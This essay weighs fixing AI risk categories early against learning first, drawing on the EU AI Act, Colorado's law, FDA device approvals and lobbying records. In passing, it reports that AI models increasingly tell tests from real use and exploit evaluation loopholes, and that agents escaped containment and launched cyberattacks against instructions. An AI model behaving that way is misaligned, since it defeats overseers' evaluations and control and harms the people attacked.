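# Fixing risk categories early or learning first in AI governance

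## Risk categories and the two ways to set them

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often sort systems into risk categories by the harm they could do, and a system's category determines which duties apply to it. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, is a prominent example. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes four levels of risk. The EU bans a few practices outright, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, asks for transparency from a group below them and leaves the rest unregulated.

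Lawmakers can arrive at such categories in two ways. Under early codification, they write the categories into binding rules before anyone has much experience of the harms. Under learning-based governance, they start with light or temporary duties that produce evidence, then use it to set or revise the categories. Advocates of early codification expect it to make duties predictable and leave less room for lobbying, while advocates of learning expect categories that fit the harms better. The disagreement is older than AI, and much of it is about how hard a mistake is to undo.

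### What a category does

A risk category has a trigger, a class and duties. The trigger is a description that a product either meets or does not meet. A product that meets it falls into the class, which brings the duties. Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, scores the applicants and gives a recruiter a shortlist.

This tool falls under point 4(a) of *Annex III*, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses in eight areas. The point covers systems intended for recruitment, including those meant to "analyse and filter job applications". The provider, the company placing the tool on the market, defines its intended purpose and must determine before the first sale whether the point applies. The tool is still covered if a recruiter checks every shortlist. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does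 not affect whether a use falls within the annex, because it does not change what the tool is for.

The CV tool therefore counts as a high-risk AI system, and so does software that marks exams or sets the price of a person's life insurance. These products have little in common technically, but the category allows a regulator to treat them alike without proving that each one is dangerous.

BRCC's briefing for businesses, *When does AI become “high-risk”?*, lists the duties as risk management, documentation, human oversight, monitoring and governance. The employer who uses the tool also has obligations, such as telling the people affected that AI is in use and assigning competent staff to oversee it, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). These duties do not amount to a ban, and they are not yet binding. The rules for Annex III systems apply from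 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

Small changes in purpose can move a product into or out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Employment* page has two neighbouring cases. A tool that only organises incoming CVs into a searchable database meets the trigger but is not classed as high-risk, because narrow procedural tasks are exempt. A tool that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy does not meet the trigger, because the candidate runs it outside the employer's control. All three products could run on the same language model, but this part of the Act categorises them by use rather than by underlying technology.

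### Rules and standards

Lawyers use "rule" in a narrow sense, for a requirement whose content lawmakers fix in advance. Courts or regulators settle the content of a "standard" case by case. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) illustrates the difference with driving. A ban on exceeding 25 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on "excessively high speeds" in bad weather is a standard. A driver can check compliance with the rule on a speedometer. The standard fits more situations, but the driver may learn what it meant only after a court has decided.

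Rules typically cost more to create, whereas standards cost more for people to interpret and for adjudicators to apply, as the legal scholar Louis Kaplow observed in a 1992 article quoted in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023). To write a good rule, lawmakers need information before anyone has acted, and they have the least of it when they codify early. A standard postpones that expense, and each decided case adds to what the next judge knows, but in the meantime companies have to guess what the standard requires.

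Real categories mix the two forms. "Analyse and filter job applications" works much like a speed limit. The exemption for procedural tasks is closer to a standard, because someone has to judge whether a tool materially influences who gets hired. "Competent" oversight also needs interpretation. A law can therefore have a fixed list of categories and still leave much open about what falls into each one and what the law then requires.

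### The dilemma of control and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

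*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why a technology's effects are hard to foresee early and why the technology is hard to change later. Early designs are still changing, and their effects appear only when people use them widely and adjust their behaviour around them. That adjustment also gives some groups an interest in keeping the technology as it is. An employer can easily drop a CV-screening tool while trying it out on one vacancy, but once it has cut its recruitment team and rebuilt hiring around the tool, it will resist a rule that requires changes, even if by then everyone can see whom the tool rejects.

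The dilemma is only a tendency. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces it to assumptions about time, knowledge and power, any of which may fail. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives examples from environmental and safety regulation. When a new technology causes harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, regulators can act before they have experience with the technology itself. Failures in nuclear power and civil aviation are rare and hard to predict, but a limited number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. The article classes other risks as difficult, including those that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation and those that come from diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, seems to belong in this difficult group.

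To keep control possible, Collingridge looked for decisions with a low "control cost", meaning what it takes to correct a decision that proves mistaken, and he advised keeping several options open. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with this advice. The advice applies to risk categories too, because setting one is a decision that may prove mistaken. A category's control cost is separate from that of the technology it governs.

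The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, a newer version of Collingridge's dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge's version concerns technology becoming hard to change, and the newer one adds that the measures themselves can become hard to change too.

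A United Nations scientific panel reached much the same view in July 2026. It warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel.

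Time alone may not produce the missing evidence, either. Bengio and colleagues note that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a regulator could wait for years and still receive test results that understate the danger.

### The case for codifying early

The clearest example of fixing risk categories early is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the Parliament and Council adopted. The Commission argues that a closed list of uses keeps the rules targeted and spares most AI systems in the listed areas from regulation. It also points out that the classification has the same effect in every member state. A provider can look up a CV tool in the annex before building it, and should get the same answer in Lisbon as in Helsinki.

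Advocates can add that lawmakers often know more than the dilemma implies. Hiring discrimination long predates software, and the Commission gives the risk of perpetuating historical patterns of discrimination as a reason for regulating recruitment tools. This is fair, but the successes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* where the mechanisms were familiar mostly involve physical flows of material and energy, and a recruiter's reaction to a score is harder to predict than the behaviour of sulphur in the air.

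Another argument for fixing categories early is political. If companies gain the means and the motive to resist regulation as a technology spreads, lawmakers should define the categories before that happens. Demands for more evidence can be a form of resistance. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recall that appeals to evidence served to delay regulation and protect industry in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks.

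The most urgent argument for acting early concerns irreversible harms. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said in September 2026 that AI agents had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks against instructions, and he called for action now. His call supports acting early but does not by itself support a fixed list of risk categories, and advocates of learning first could accept much of it.

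### The case for learning first

An early category is a guess about where harm will arise, and it may remain in place after the reasons for it no longer hold. Companies build their compliance departments around the categories, auditors sell services based on them, and a firm that has paid to meet a duty may not want its competitors excused. Lock-in occurs when a category persists after it is known to be mistaken, because changing it is slow, costly or blocked. Genus and Stirling describe an older case. In the 1930s one scientist, Kehoe, was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings came to determine a limit for safe exposure that was precise enough for anyone to apply but wrong.

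Collingridge favoured learning first. He recommended small steps and trial and error, and held that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally. Casper and colleagues also favour learning first, although they criticise delay. They argue that the first objective of AI regulation must be to help people identify, study and deliberate about the risks, and they set out 15 regulatory goals for doing so. Their proposal differs from waiting, because a government that requires companies to look for risks and disclose them has already begun to regulate. If it imposed no duties until the evidence was in, it might find that nobody had collected any.

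*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts not only recorded injuries as evidence, but also modelling, simulation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and the history of other industries. Under that definition, learning can start before any harm occurs.

The weakness of learning first is the harm that occurs before regulators act. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Regulation did catch up, and the article counts the outcome as a success, provided that nature was resilient enough to avoid sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. A job applicant whom a faulty tool rejects may or may not find another job. No later correction would help after the catastrophes that Bengio fears. How far a society can rely on learning from experience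 depends on which of these harms it is considering.

### Timing, specificity and ease of change

The two camps often fail to address each other's arguments because they treat three separate choices as one: when to set a category, how specific to make it, and how hard to make it to change. A legislature could act early with a broad category that a regulator may revise every year, or wait a decade and enact a narrow one that only another statute can alter. A category set early need not be rigid, although critics of early codification tend to assume it will be.

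A risk category and its duties can start on different dates. The EU published the text covering CV tools in 2024, but a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards for companies were late. The CV tool has had a category for more than two years but does not yet have to meet the main requirements.

Requirements within a single regime can vary in specificity. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) offers policymakers a framework for deciding how specific each requirement should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. A statute might require only adequate testing and leave the method to a technical standard. The AI Act makes some fine distinctions in the law itself. Annex III classifies software that rates the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, but not software that rates only companies.

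The EU has also made some of its texts easier to change than others. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III is exhaustive. The European Commission can change it only under conditions set by the Act, and only by delegated act, a measure that changes limited parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. The practical examples in the guidelines are not exhaustive, and the Commission may update them over time. It could therefore revise its CV database example without changing the annex, but it could not use an example to add a new high-risk use.

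When these choices are considered separately, the claimed benefits depend on different ones. A company gets predictability from a specific category that doesn't change, whether lawmakers wrote it early or late. Protection from lobbying depends on timing, but also on how easily companies can reopen the question later. Lock-in depends mainly on how easily the categories can be changed. These benefits conflict, because a procedure that lets a regulator correct errors quickly also gives lobbyists more chances to ask for exemptions and companies less reason to trust the current list. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends using early opportunities to build frameworks that are "flexible but robust", a phrase that doesn't settle how much of one to give up for the other.

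The revision histories of three systems offer evidence on that exchange. The United States has sorted medical devices into three classes since 1976, and its Food and Drug Administration has long experience with reclassification, which means moving a product or use from one category to another. Lawmakers are revising the AI Act's Annex III and the list of product laws in its Annex I before the Act's main duties have taken effect. Scaling policies, in which AI companies link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it requires, are mostly voluntary and change fastest. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025.

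## How fixed categories make duties predictable

The company selling the CV-screening tool has to decide how much to spend on it long before any regulator looks at it. If the company knows the tool falls under Annex III, it can get quotes for the required documentation, budget for staff to monitor the tool after the sale, and add the total to the price. If it knows the tool falls outside the annex, it can leave these costs out. If it doesn't know, it has to allow for anything from no duties to a demand for new tests that delays the launch by a year.

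Delay also affects whether companies invest. According to *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies*, many countries take 12 to 18 months to authorise novel foods, which generally leaves developers an average return of about 21%, within the 15% to 25% that companies typically aim for. The article cites research on genetically modified crops in which businesses suspended further investment when decisions took longer than six years. Lengthy assessment shortens the period of patent-protected sales because patent terms run from filing, and *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that EU law has no mechanism for giving device makers the time back. Companies can plan around a delay of known length, but they may never start if it could be anywhere from one year to six.

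A fixed category also lets a company gather proof of compliance while it builds the product. The CV tool's developers can record where the training data came from as they collect it, which is much easier than reconstructing the history for an inspector three years later. EU law also presumes that a company complies if it follows certain technical standards, called harmonised standards. Under a vague duty of "reasonable care", the company has to persuade a court afterwards that it did enough. Since it knows its own costs better than the court does, it also has a reason to exaggerate how expensive more care would have been.

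### When a rule is worth its cost

This predictability requires someone to work out the rule in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, weighed this drafting work against the extra work of interpreting a standard, which grows with every use of the law. Writing a rule saves that interpretation each time the same question comes up, but if the question is rare, lawmakers put a lot of work into settling cases that may never arise. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act on a rule if they can easily find out what it requires.

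An invented example shows how often a law must be applied before a rule costs less than a standard. Suppose a rule on CV tools costs €10 million to write and a standard costs €2 million. Applying the law to one product, which means a company and a regulator working out what it requires, costs €20,000 under the rule and €60,000 under the standard. The rule costs €8 million more to write but saves €40,000 per application, so it breaks even after 200 applications. If lawmakers get the rule wrong and have to rewrite it once at full cost, its extra drafting cost rises to €18 million and it breaks even after 450 applications.

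| Applications | Rule, never rewritten | Rule, rewritten once | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €12 million | €22 million | €8 million |
| 200 | €14 million | €24 million | €14 million |
| 450 | €19 million | €29 million | €29 million |
| 1,000 | €30 million | €40 million | €62 million |

In a market with 1,000 applications, the rule costs less even if lawmakers rewrite it once. A regulator that handles a dozen products a year would need almost 17 years to recover the cost of a rule that never changed, and more than 37 years if lawmakers rewrote it once.

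Lawmakers can also begin with a standard and write the rule later. If they use the standard for the first 100 applications and then write a rule that works, the total cost is €18 million: €2 million to write the standard, €6 million to apply it and €10 million to write the rule. Writing the rule first would have cost €12 million over the same 100 applications if the rule was right, and €22 million if it needed a rewrite. On these figures, writing the rule first is cheaper on average if the chance of a rewrite is below 60%.

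The calculation favours early rules in some respects. It assumes that lawmakers correct a bad rule promptly, and it leaves out the harm the rule does before they correct it and the money companies spend adapting to the new version. It also assumes that companies can apply the rule cheaply. If they can't tell what the rule requires, society pays to draft it and then pays to work out its meaning case by case, as it would under a standard.

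### Pioneers and followers in device approval

The economist Ariel Stern measured something close to the value of predictability in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017). She examined whether the first company to seek US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a new kind of medical device waits longer than the companies that follow it. An earlier version, a chapter of her doctoral dissertation *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), covers 847 approved high-risk devices whose makers applied between 1977 and 2007. These fall into 249 product codes, which the FDA uses to group devices with the same technology and purpose, such as silicone breast implants.

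Stern compared the first device in each code with the first one whose maker applied after the FDA had approved the pioneer, so the later company had a completed precedent to study. She controlled for the company and its number of earlier approvals, the medical specialty, the year and whether the device had priority review. Approval took 34% longer for pioneers, a difference of about 7.2 months. She found no statistically significant delay for the second, third or fourth device in a code.

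The seven-month delay equalled about 16% of the 3.8 years that the average pioneer had the market to itself. Stern estimates its cost at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. This may deter companies short of capital from going first. Among makers of cardiovascular devices, such companies formed a smaller share of pioneers than of followers, although the difference was at best marginally significant.

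Stern tested whether the delay arises because the FDA needs time to understand unfamiliar technology. She studied cardiovascular devices, because the FDA sometimes gives a new product code to a redesign of something it already knows. For example, it approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984, and from 1997 it gave some redesigned versions new codes. If unfamiliarity caused the delay, the first device in one of these later codes should have passed quickly. Across eight groups of related heart devices, however, the first device in a new code still took 5 to 7 months longer, even after she accounted for whether it was the first of its technological type. She concludes that technological novelty explains little of the delay, but her estimate for novelty has a margin of error of about 11 months either way, so novelty could still matter a good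 deal.

Her other explanation is that neither companies nor reviewers knew what a good application should contain. Between March 2008 and April 2010, the FDA published four guidance documents explaining how it would evaluate devices in nine cardiovascular product codes. Approval times then fell in all four groups of devices. For drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release medication, the average dropped from 15.4 months to 8.8. Stern matched the affected applications with similar ones in codes without guidance and estimated that the guidance shortened approval times by an average of 6.1 months, or 41%.

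This part of the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Only 15 of the 64 applications in the affected codes came after the guidance, and the FDA chose which devices to cover, perhaps favouring popular ones. Stern ended her main sample with applications from 2007 because more recent records would have contained only the fastest approvals. The guidance came out after that, so the later applications may look quick partly for the same reason.

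### Knowing the category and knowing its requirements

Every device in the study belonged to the FDA's highest risk class. A pioneer could know its class and still wait seven months longer than its first follower, because the class did not determine what evidence the FDA would accept. US law requires "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", and a company can try to provide it with anything from a well-controlled trial to a study without matched controls. Stern describes the extreme case of Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts. In 2002 the company believed it was close to approval, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

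A company that knows only its category knows it will have duties, but can't yet estimate what they will cost. Sellers of CV tools in the EU have been in this position because the technical standards for high-risk systems are late. Makers of medical software face the same problem. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* uses Stern's distinction between unfamiliar technology and unclear application requirements, and finds that a lack of knowledge can keep companies, especially start-ups, out of the market. Those that do enter have to pay for new expertise.

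Large companies also have difficulty when no category exists. In interviews for *Stuck in translation*, people working in digital health named both missing and complicated regulation as major obstacles. Missing regulation was a particular problem for established drug and device companies, whose staff were used to strict approval procedures and responded to uncertainty with caution. A category would address part of that problem by establishing which procedure applies. The interviews record participants' own explanations, though, and can't show how many products the uncertainty stopped.

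Stern suggests that the FDA could save time by publishing guidance earlier, but in the cases she studied, the FDA wrote its guidance after approving several devices. By the time it published criteria for drug-eluting stents, it had received five applications and approved four. Its reviewers had presumably learned which trials were informative and which questions they kept having to ask. Her data can't show whether guidance written before the first application would have saved as much time, or would have required the wrong tests.

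This weakens the case for writing every requirement at the start, but most of the case for fixing a category early still holds. Lawmakers could fix the category first and let regulators write detailed requirements after handling some applications. The earliest companies would then pay for information that their competitors get free, as the device pioneers did. A regulator could reduce that burden by discussing the evidence it expects with each early applicant before the company runs its tests.

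### Whether AI uses vary too much

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and his co-authors have argued that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules. If they are right, a company may learn very little from its category. The developers of a CV-screening tool and of life insurance pricing software both know that they must manage risks, but a test that detects a biased shortlist won't detect a mispriced policy. Companies can learn less from each other's experience when their category covers a wider range of products.

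Stern's comparison of devices with drugs gives this objection some support. Among 693 new drugs, the first product for a disease took an average of 19.3 months to review, compared with 23.5 months for drugs as a whole. Among devices, first products took longer than average. Stern points out that patients take almost all drugs in one of a few ways and that drug trials normally follow the same three phases, whereas surgeons and patients use devices in hundreds of ways. Regulators have not managed to write instructions for device trials that cover both pacemakers and breast implants and are still specific enough to guide either. The FDA's much longer experience with drugs may also explain part of the difference.

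Defenders of categories can reply that detailed requirements can be narrower than the category they fall under. A company can tell from the high-risk category whether it has the main duties, which is useful even when other companies in the category make very different products. Regulators can then write requirements for narrower groups, as the FDA did for stents and heart valves. Kaplow separates how detailed a law should be from whether lawmakers or judges give it content, which allows for a rule that contains many distinctions and is still settled in advance.

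However, each distinction adds to drafting costs. In the invented example, suppose the 1,000 applications fell into groups of uses so different that each group needed its own €10 million rule. With four rules, the total cost would be €60 million, just under the €62 million for a single standard, but a fifth would raise it to €70 million. Detailed requirements are therefore easier to justify for a common use such as CV screening than for one with few suppliers.

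Coglianese prefers management-based regulation, which requires each company to analyse the risks of its own system, plan for them and keep monitoring the results. This copes well with variety, and the AI Act's risk-management duty already resembles it. A regulator that wants to spare low-risk products still needs categories to say which companies must do the analysis. Companies also lose some of the predictability they want. The seller of the CV tool would know that it needed a plan, but it would have to guess how thorough the plan should be until the regulator had judged a few.

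## Whether early codification resists lobbying

The company selling the CV-screening tool can plan around a risk category, but it would usually prefer to be outside it, either by redesigning the tool or by persuading officials to change the category. Supporters of early codification expect such lobbying to be harder if the rule is written early, for two reasons. First, few companies have yet built a business that the rule would threaten, so fewer fight it. Second, once the list is law, anyone who wants to change it has to do so in public.

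### Procedures that bind later officials

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987), in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, supply much of the theory behind the second reason. They asked how the politicians who pass a law can stop the agency that applies it from departing from what they agreed. Constant supervision takes a lot of effort, and by the time politicians notice a bad decision, companies may have adapted to it. Procedures do part of the job with less effort. If an agency has to announce a proposed change, take comments and give reasons, the groups that stand to lose hear about it in time to complain to the legislature.

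Suppose a law lists CV screening as high-risk and, ten years later, a regulator on good terms with software companies wants to take it off the list. Under such procedures, the regulator has to publish its plan and defend it with evidence, and unions and anti-discrimination groups can object before the list changes.

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue that politicians design procedures to favour the groups that were strong when the law passed, which they call stacking the deck. Those groups may be job applicants or software companies. The procedures also bind agencies much more tightly than legislatures, which can rewrite the list of risk categories and the procedures together.

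### Who writes the first list

The economist George Stigler argued in a 1971 article that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that readers came to identify Stigler's article with "regulatory capture", although he never used the phrase in it.

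Lobbying can defeat a rule whose benefits exceed its costs when the costs fall on a few firms and the benefits are spread across many people. Suppose a testing duty would cost five sellers of CV tools €4 million each and would be worth €20 to each of two million job applicants. Its benefits would total €40 million, twice its total cost of €20 million. Each seller would still gain by spending anything up to €4 million to defeat it, while hardly any applicant would write a letter supporting it for the sake of €20.

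*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes rapidly, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to AI, and the gap in knowledge is widest when lawmakers codify early. Companies that win an exemption at that point benefit from anything that makes the exemption hard to change.

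Stigler's claim is too sweeping to settle whether early codification resists lobbying. An anniversary essay at ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, and governments do impose rules that industries have fought hard against. But both his argument and the commitment argument imply that a durable list protects whoever prevailed when it was written, so its resistance to lobbying depends on who prevailed.

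### General-purpose AI in the AI Act, 2021 to 2024

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the largest technology companies already knew what they had at stake. Google had told the Commission in private that it was an "AI first company", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023). The Observatory has published many of the relevant documents, which it got through freedom of information requests. Because it campaigns against corporate lobbying, the documents are stronger evidence than the conclusions it draws from them.

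Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI by mid-January 2023. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) found that companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of them. Google had the most meetings, with 28, followed by the European consumer group BEUC, with 18. Industry's share rose to two-thirds of the 277 meetings recorded between January and October 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Senior Commission officials held 84 of their 97 meetings on AI that year with industry. These counts are incomplete because most MEPs did not have to report meetings, nor did diplomats in the Council, where member states' governments negotiate. The counts also measure only access, which may not lead to influence.

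The 2021 proposal had no category for general-purpose AI. Schyns quotes Council minutes in which the Commission said it saw no need to define the term because the Act regulated only high-risk uses. In 2022 France, then chairing the Council, proposed duties for providers of general-purpose systems. Google replied in a July paper that these systems were not themselves high-risk and that some of the requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft wrote to the next chair, the Czech Republic, that the Act did not need a section on general-purpose AI. In September the US government sent a paper that also argued the duties would be burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet.

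In December 2022 the Council adopted a text that left the detailed rules to a later Commission measure. Schyns infers that the lobbying worked, but acknowledges that this is hard to establish because the Council is secretive. Lobbying may not explain the outcome. According to the minutes, some governments were already saying in May 2022, two months before Google's paper, that the Act should not cover general-purpose AI, although a Google vice-president had made the company's case at a public event in April. Postponing the detailed rules is also an obvious way for a divided Council to reach agreement.

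France's change of position supports the argument for acting early. In 2022 it was proposing duties. By autumn 2023, France, Germany and Italy were reportedly resisting any regulation of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. Between those dates, the French start-up Mistral AI launched and raised €105 million within four weeks, with a former French digital minister, Cédric O, as a co-founding adviser. He argued publicly that the proposed rules would prevent European language models from emerging. The sequence fits the claim that categories become harder to write once a country has an industry to protect. It doesn't prove that Mistral changed the government's mind, since ChatGPT's success had also made France more worried about depending on American companies.

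The 2024 Act covers these models despite the resistance. It gives their providers separate duties and leaves the models outside the high-risk class by default, roughly the arrangement Parliament had adopted in June 2023. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo (2023), for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, that the company supported the separate category.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

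The Commission's first draft treated every AI system intended for a use in Annex III as high-risk. Uber told the Commission this was "problematic" for employment and that it wanted case-by-case assessment. In September 2022, OpenAI asked officials to exclude software that drafts job descriptions or exam questions. Governments were considering their own exemption that year. A Council of the EU working paper discusses one for systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision.

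Parliament's version of June 2023 let companies notify the authorities if they believed their system posed no significant risk. The negotiators then moved towards a list of conditions. Under the compromise in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), an Annex III system would be high-risk unless its provider assessed it against three criteria and decided otherwise. The provider would have to document the assessment and register the system, and authorities could make random checks. Parliament wanted criteria that gave providers still more freedom.

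In a statement published by AlgorithmWatch, more than a hundred civil society organisations called the exemption a "dangerous loophole" because it would let companies decide whether the law applied to them. Parliament's own lawyers had doubts too. The Observatory describes their criticism as a legal opinion, but when Schmalenberger (2023) requested the document in *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*, Parliament replied that its Legal Service had written only an informal paper. Leading MEPs nevertheless kept the exemption, according to Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act*. It became Article 6(3), under which a provider can now declare that its searchable CV database is not high-risk.

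Perrigo and Corporate Europe Observatory published several requests that can be compared with later texts.

| Company and year | Request | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | Drop an amendment making some generators of human-like text high-risk | Parliament's June 2023 version left it out |
| OpenAI, 2022 | Keep tools that draft job descriptions out of the high-risk class | The Act exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions |
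| Microsoft, 2023 | Let companies use the exemption without notifying authorities | The September 2023 compromise required registration |
| Google, 2023 | Reject a separate tier for the most advanced models | The Act has one |
| Google and Microsoft, 2023 | Remove copyright disclosure for foundation models | The Act requires a public summary of training content |

Critics usually cite the lobbying successes. An adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo of the first, "They got what they asked for." The text did match the request, but that doesn't establish that the request caused it. Governments and other companies also wanted a narrower high-risk class, and a lawmaker could reasonably think that drafting a job advertisement is less dangerous than rejecting applicants. The failures involve some of the best-funded lobbyists in Brussels.

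Shared wording would be better evidence of lobbying influence than meetings. Meta sent governments a 134-page document laid out like the negotiators' working table, with Meta's proposed text in the column where the agreed text would normally go. If sentences from that column appeared in the law but in no earlier draft, the match would be hard to explain as coincidence.

Industry lobbying therefore influenced the first round but did not control it. Companies helped loosen the high-risk class, but they accepted duties elsewhere that they had opposed. Fixing the text then made both results harder to change.

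### Reopening the list in 2026

In November 2025, less than 16 months after the Act entered into force, the Commission proposed amending it. The governments and Parliament quickly agreed to postpone the high-risk duties but disagreed about Annex I, which lists product laws in two sections. AI in products under Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements, while products under Section B mainly follow their own safety laws.

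Parliament proposed moving everything in Section A to Section B, and in late March 2026 it adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, according to Conventus Law. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which trade associations sent to both institutions on 12 March, had called for the removal of unnecessary burdens on industry. The German machinery association VDMA complained of "double regulation" in a statement carried by PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, and welcomed a similar call from Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz.

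Governments rejected the wholesale move. In the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 17 April, the Presidency reported no support for it and warned that it would largely exempt medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. The paper's fallback options included moving some laws, "for example the Machinery Regulation". IAPP's *AI Act Omnibus* reported that talks on 28 April broke down over products already covered by other safety laws.

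Unions campaigned to keep the list intact. industriAll Europe, which represents seven million workers, warned that removing machinery, protective equipment and ten other product laws would leave dangerous gaps. On 6 May it asked the MEP Arba Kokalari to preserve the protections for workers in a letter titled *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026). That night the negotiators reached a deal that moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices where they were.

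| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March | Industry associations write to Parliament and the Council |
| Late March | Parliament backs moving all of Section A |
| 17 April | The Council Presidency names machinery as a possible concession |
| 28 April | Talks break down over Annex I |
| 6 May | industriAll Europe writes to Kokalari; negotiators agree to move machinery |
| 8 July | Parliament and the Council sign the amendment |

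For machinery, the request, the concession and the change of text are all on record. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) attributes the proposal to "sustained lobbying by sections of the machinery industry" in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers*. That inference is fair, but the ETUC was on the losing side, and Merz's intervention suggests that national industrial policy mattered too. It is unclear whether companies persuaded governments or governments already wanted the same thing.

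Industry got much less than Parliament had proposed. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) praised the machinery change, saying it would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year, but complained that makers of medical devices had been "left behind". VDMA had said during the negotiations that it would rather keep the original provisions than accept a halfway solution. Only one of the twelve product laws moved, so the fixed list withstood most of the pressure.

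Lobbying spending is a poor guide to the result. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, but the product category that changed mattered most to machine builders. Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, alleged in January 2026 that the wider package of digital amendments largely followed Big Tech lobbying. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* page includes the allegation and company responses. The allegation concerns the whole package, and can't by itself explain what happened to Annex I.

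The claim that later changes happen in public is also only partly true of the 2026 talks. Parliament voted openly, and unions learned enough to intervene before the deal. But the negotiators met behind closed doors, and the Council paper offering a concession on machinery had restricted distribution, so a citizen could see Parliament's opening demand and the final law more easily than the bargaining between them.

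The deadline may have helped the side that wanted changes. The original high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and governments wanted to agree a delay well before then, so anyone willing to hold up the whole amendment could ask for something in return for letting it pass. No published document shows a negotiator threatening to hold it up, but the machinery concession came only after the April talks had failed.

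### Colorado's delays

Colorado adopted the first broad US state law on high-risk AI, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It requires developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A system is high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, an important decision in areas such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. The CV tool would count as high-risk in Colorado, much as it does in the EU. The law was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

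Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but wrote a letter expressing reservations and asking legislators to improve it before it took effect. In spring 2025 they considered SB 25-318, which would have narrowed the law, but its sponsor withdrew it about a week after introducing it. They tried again in a special session that August but could not agree on the substance, so they passed SB 25B-004, which only moved the start date to 30 June 2026. The delay gave the legislature another regular session to rewrite the duties before any company had to meet them.

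By the end of August 2025, the critics had failed to change the definition of high-risk but had delayed the start of the duties. Delay was easier to agree on because it suited people who wanted a better law as well as people who wanted none, so it is hard to attribute to lobbying alone. The same is true of the EU's postponement, since technical standards really were late.

Early codification may give less protection against lobbying than its supporters expect if lawmakers adopt the risk categories early but leave a long gap before the duties apply. Companies and auditors that have invested in a rule tend to defend it, and a law that has not taken effect has few such defenders.

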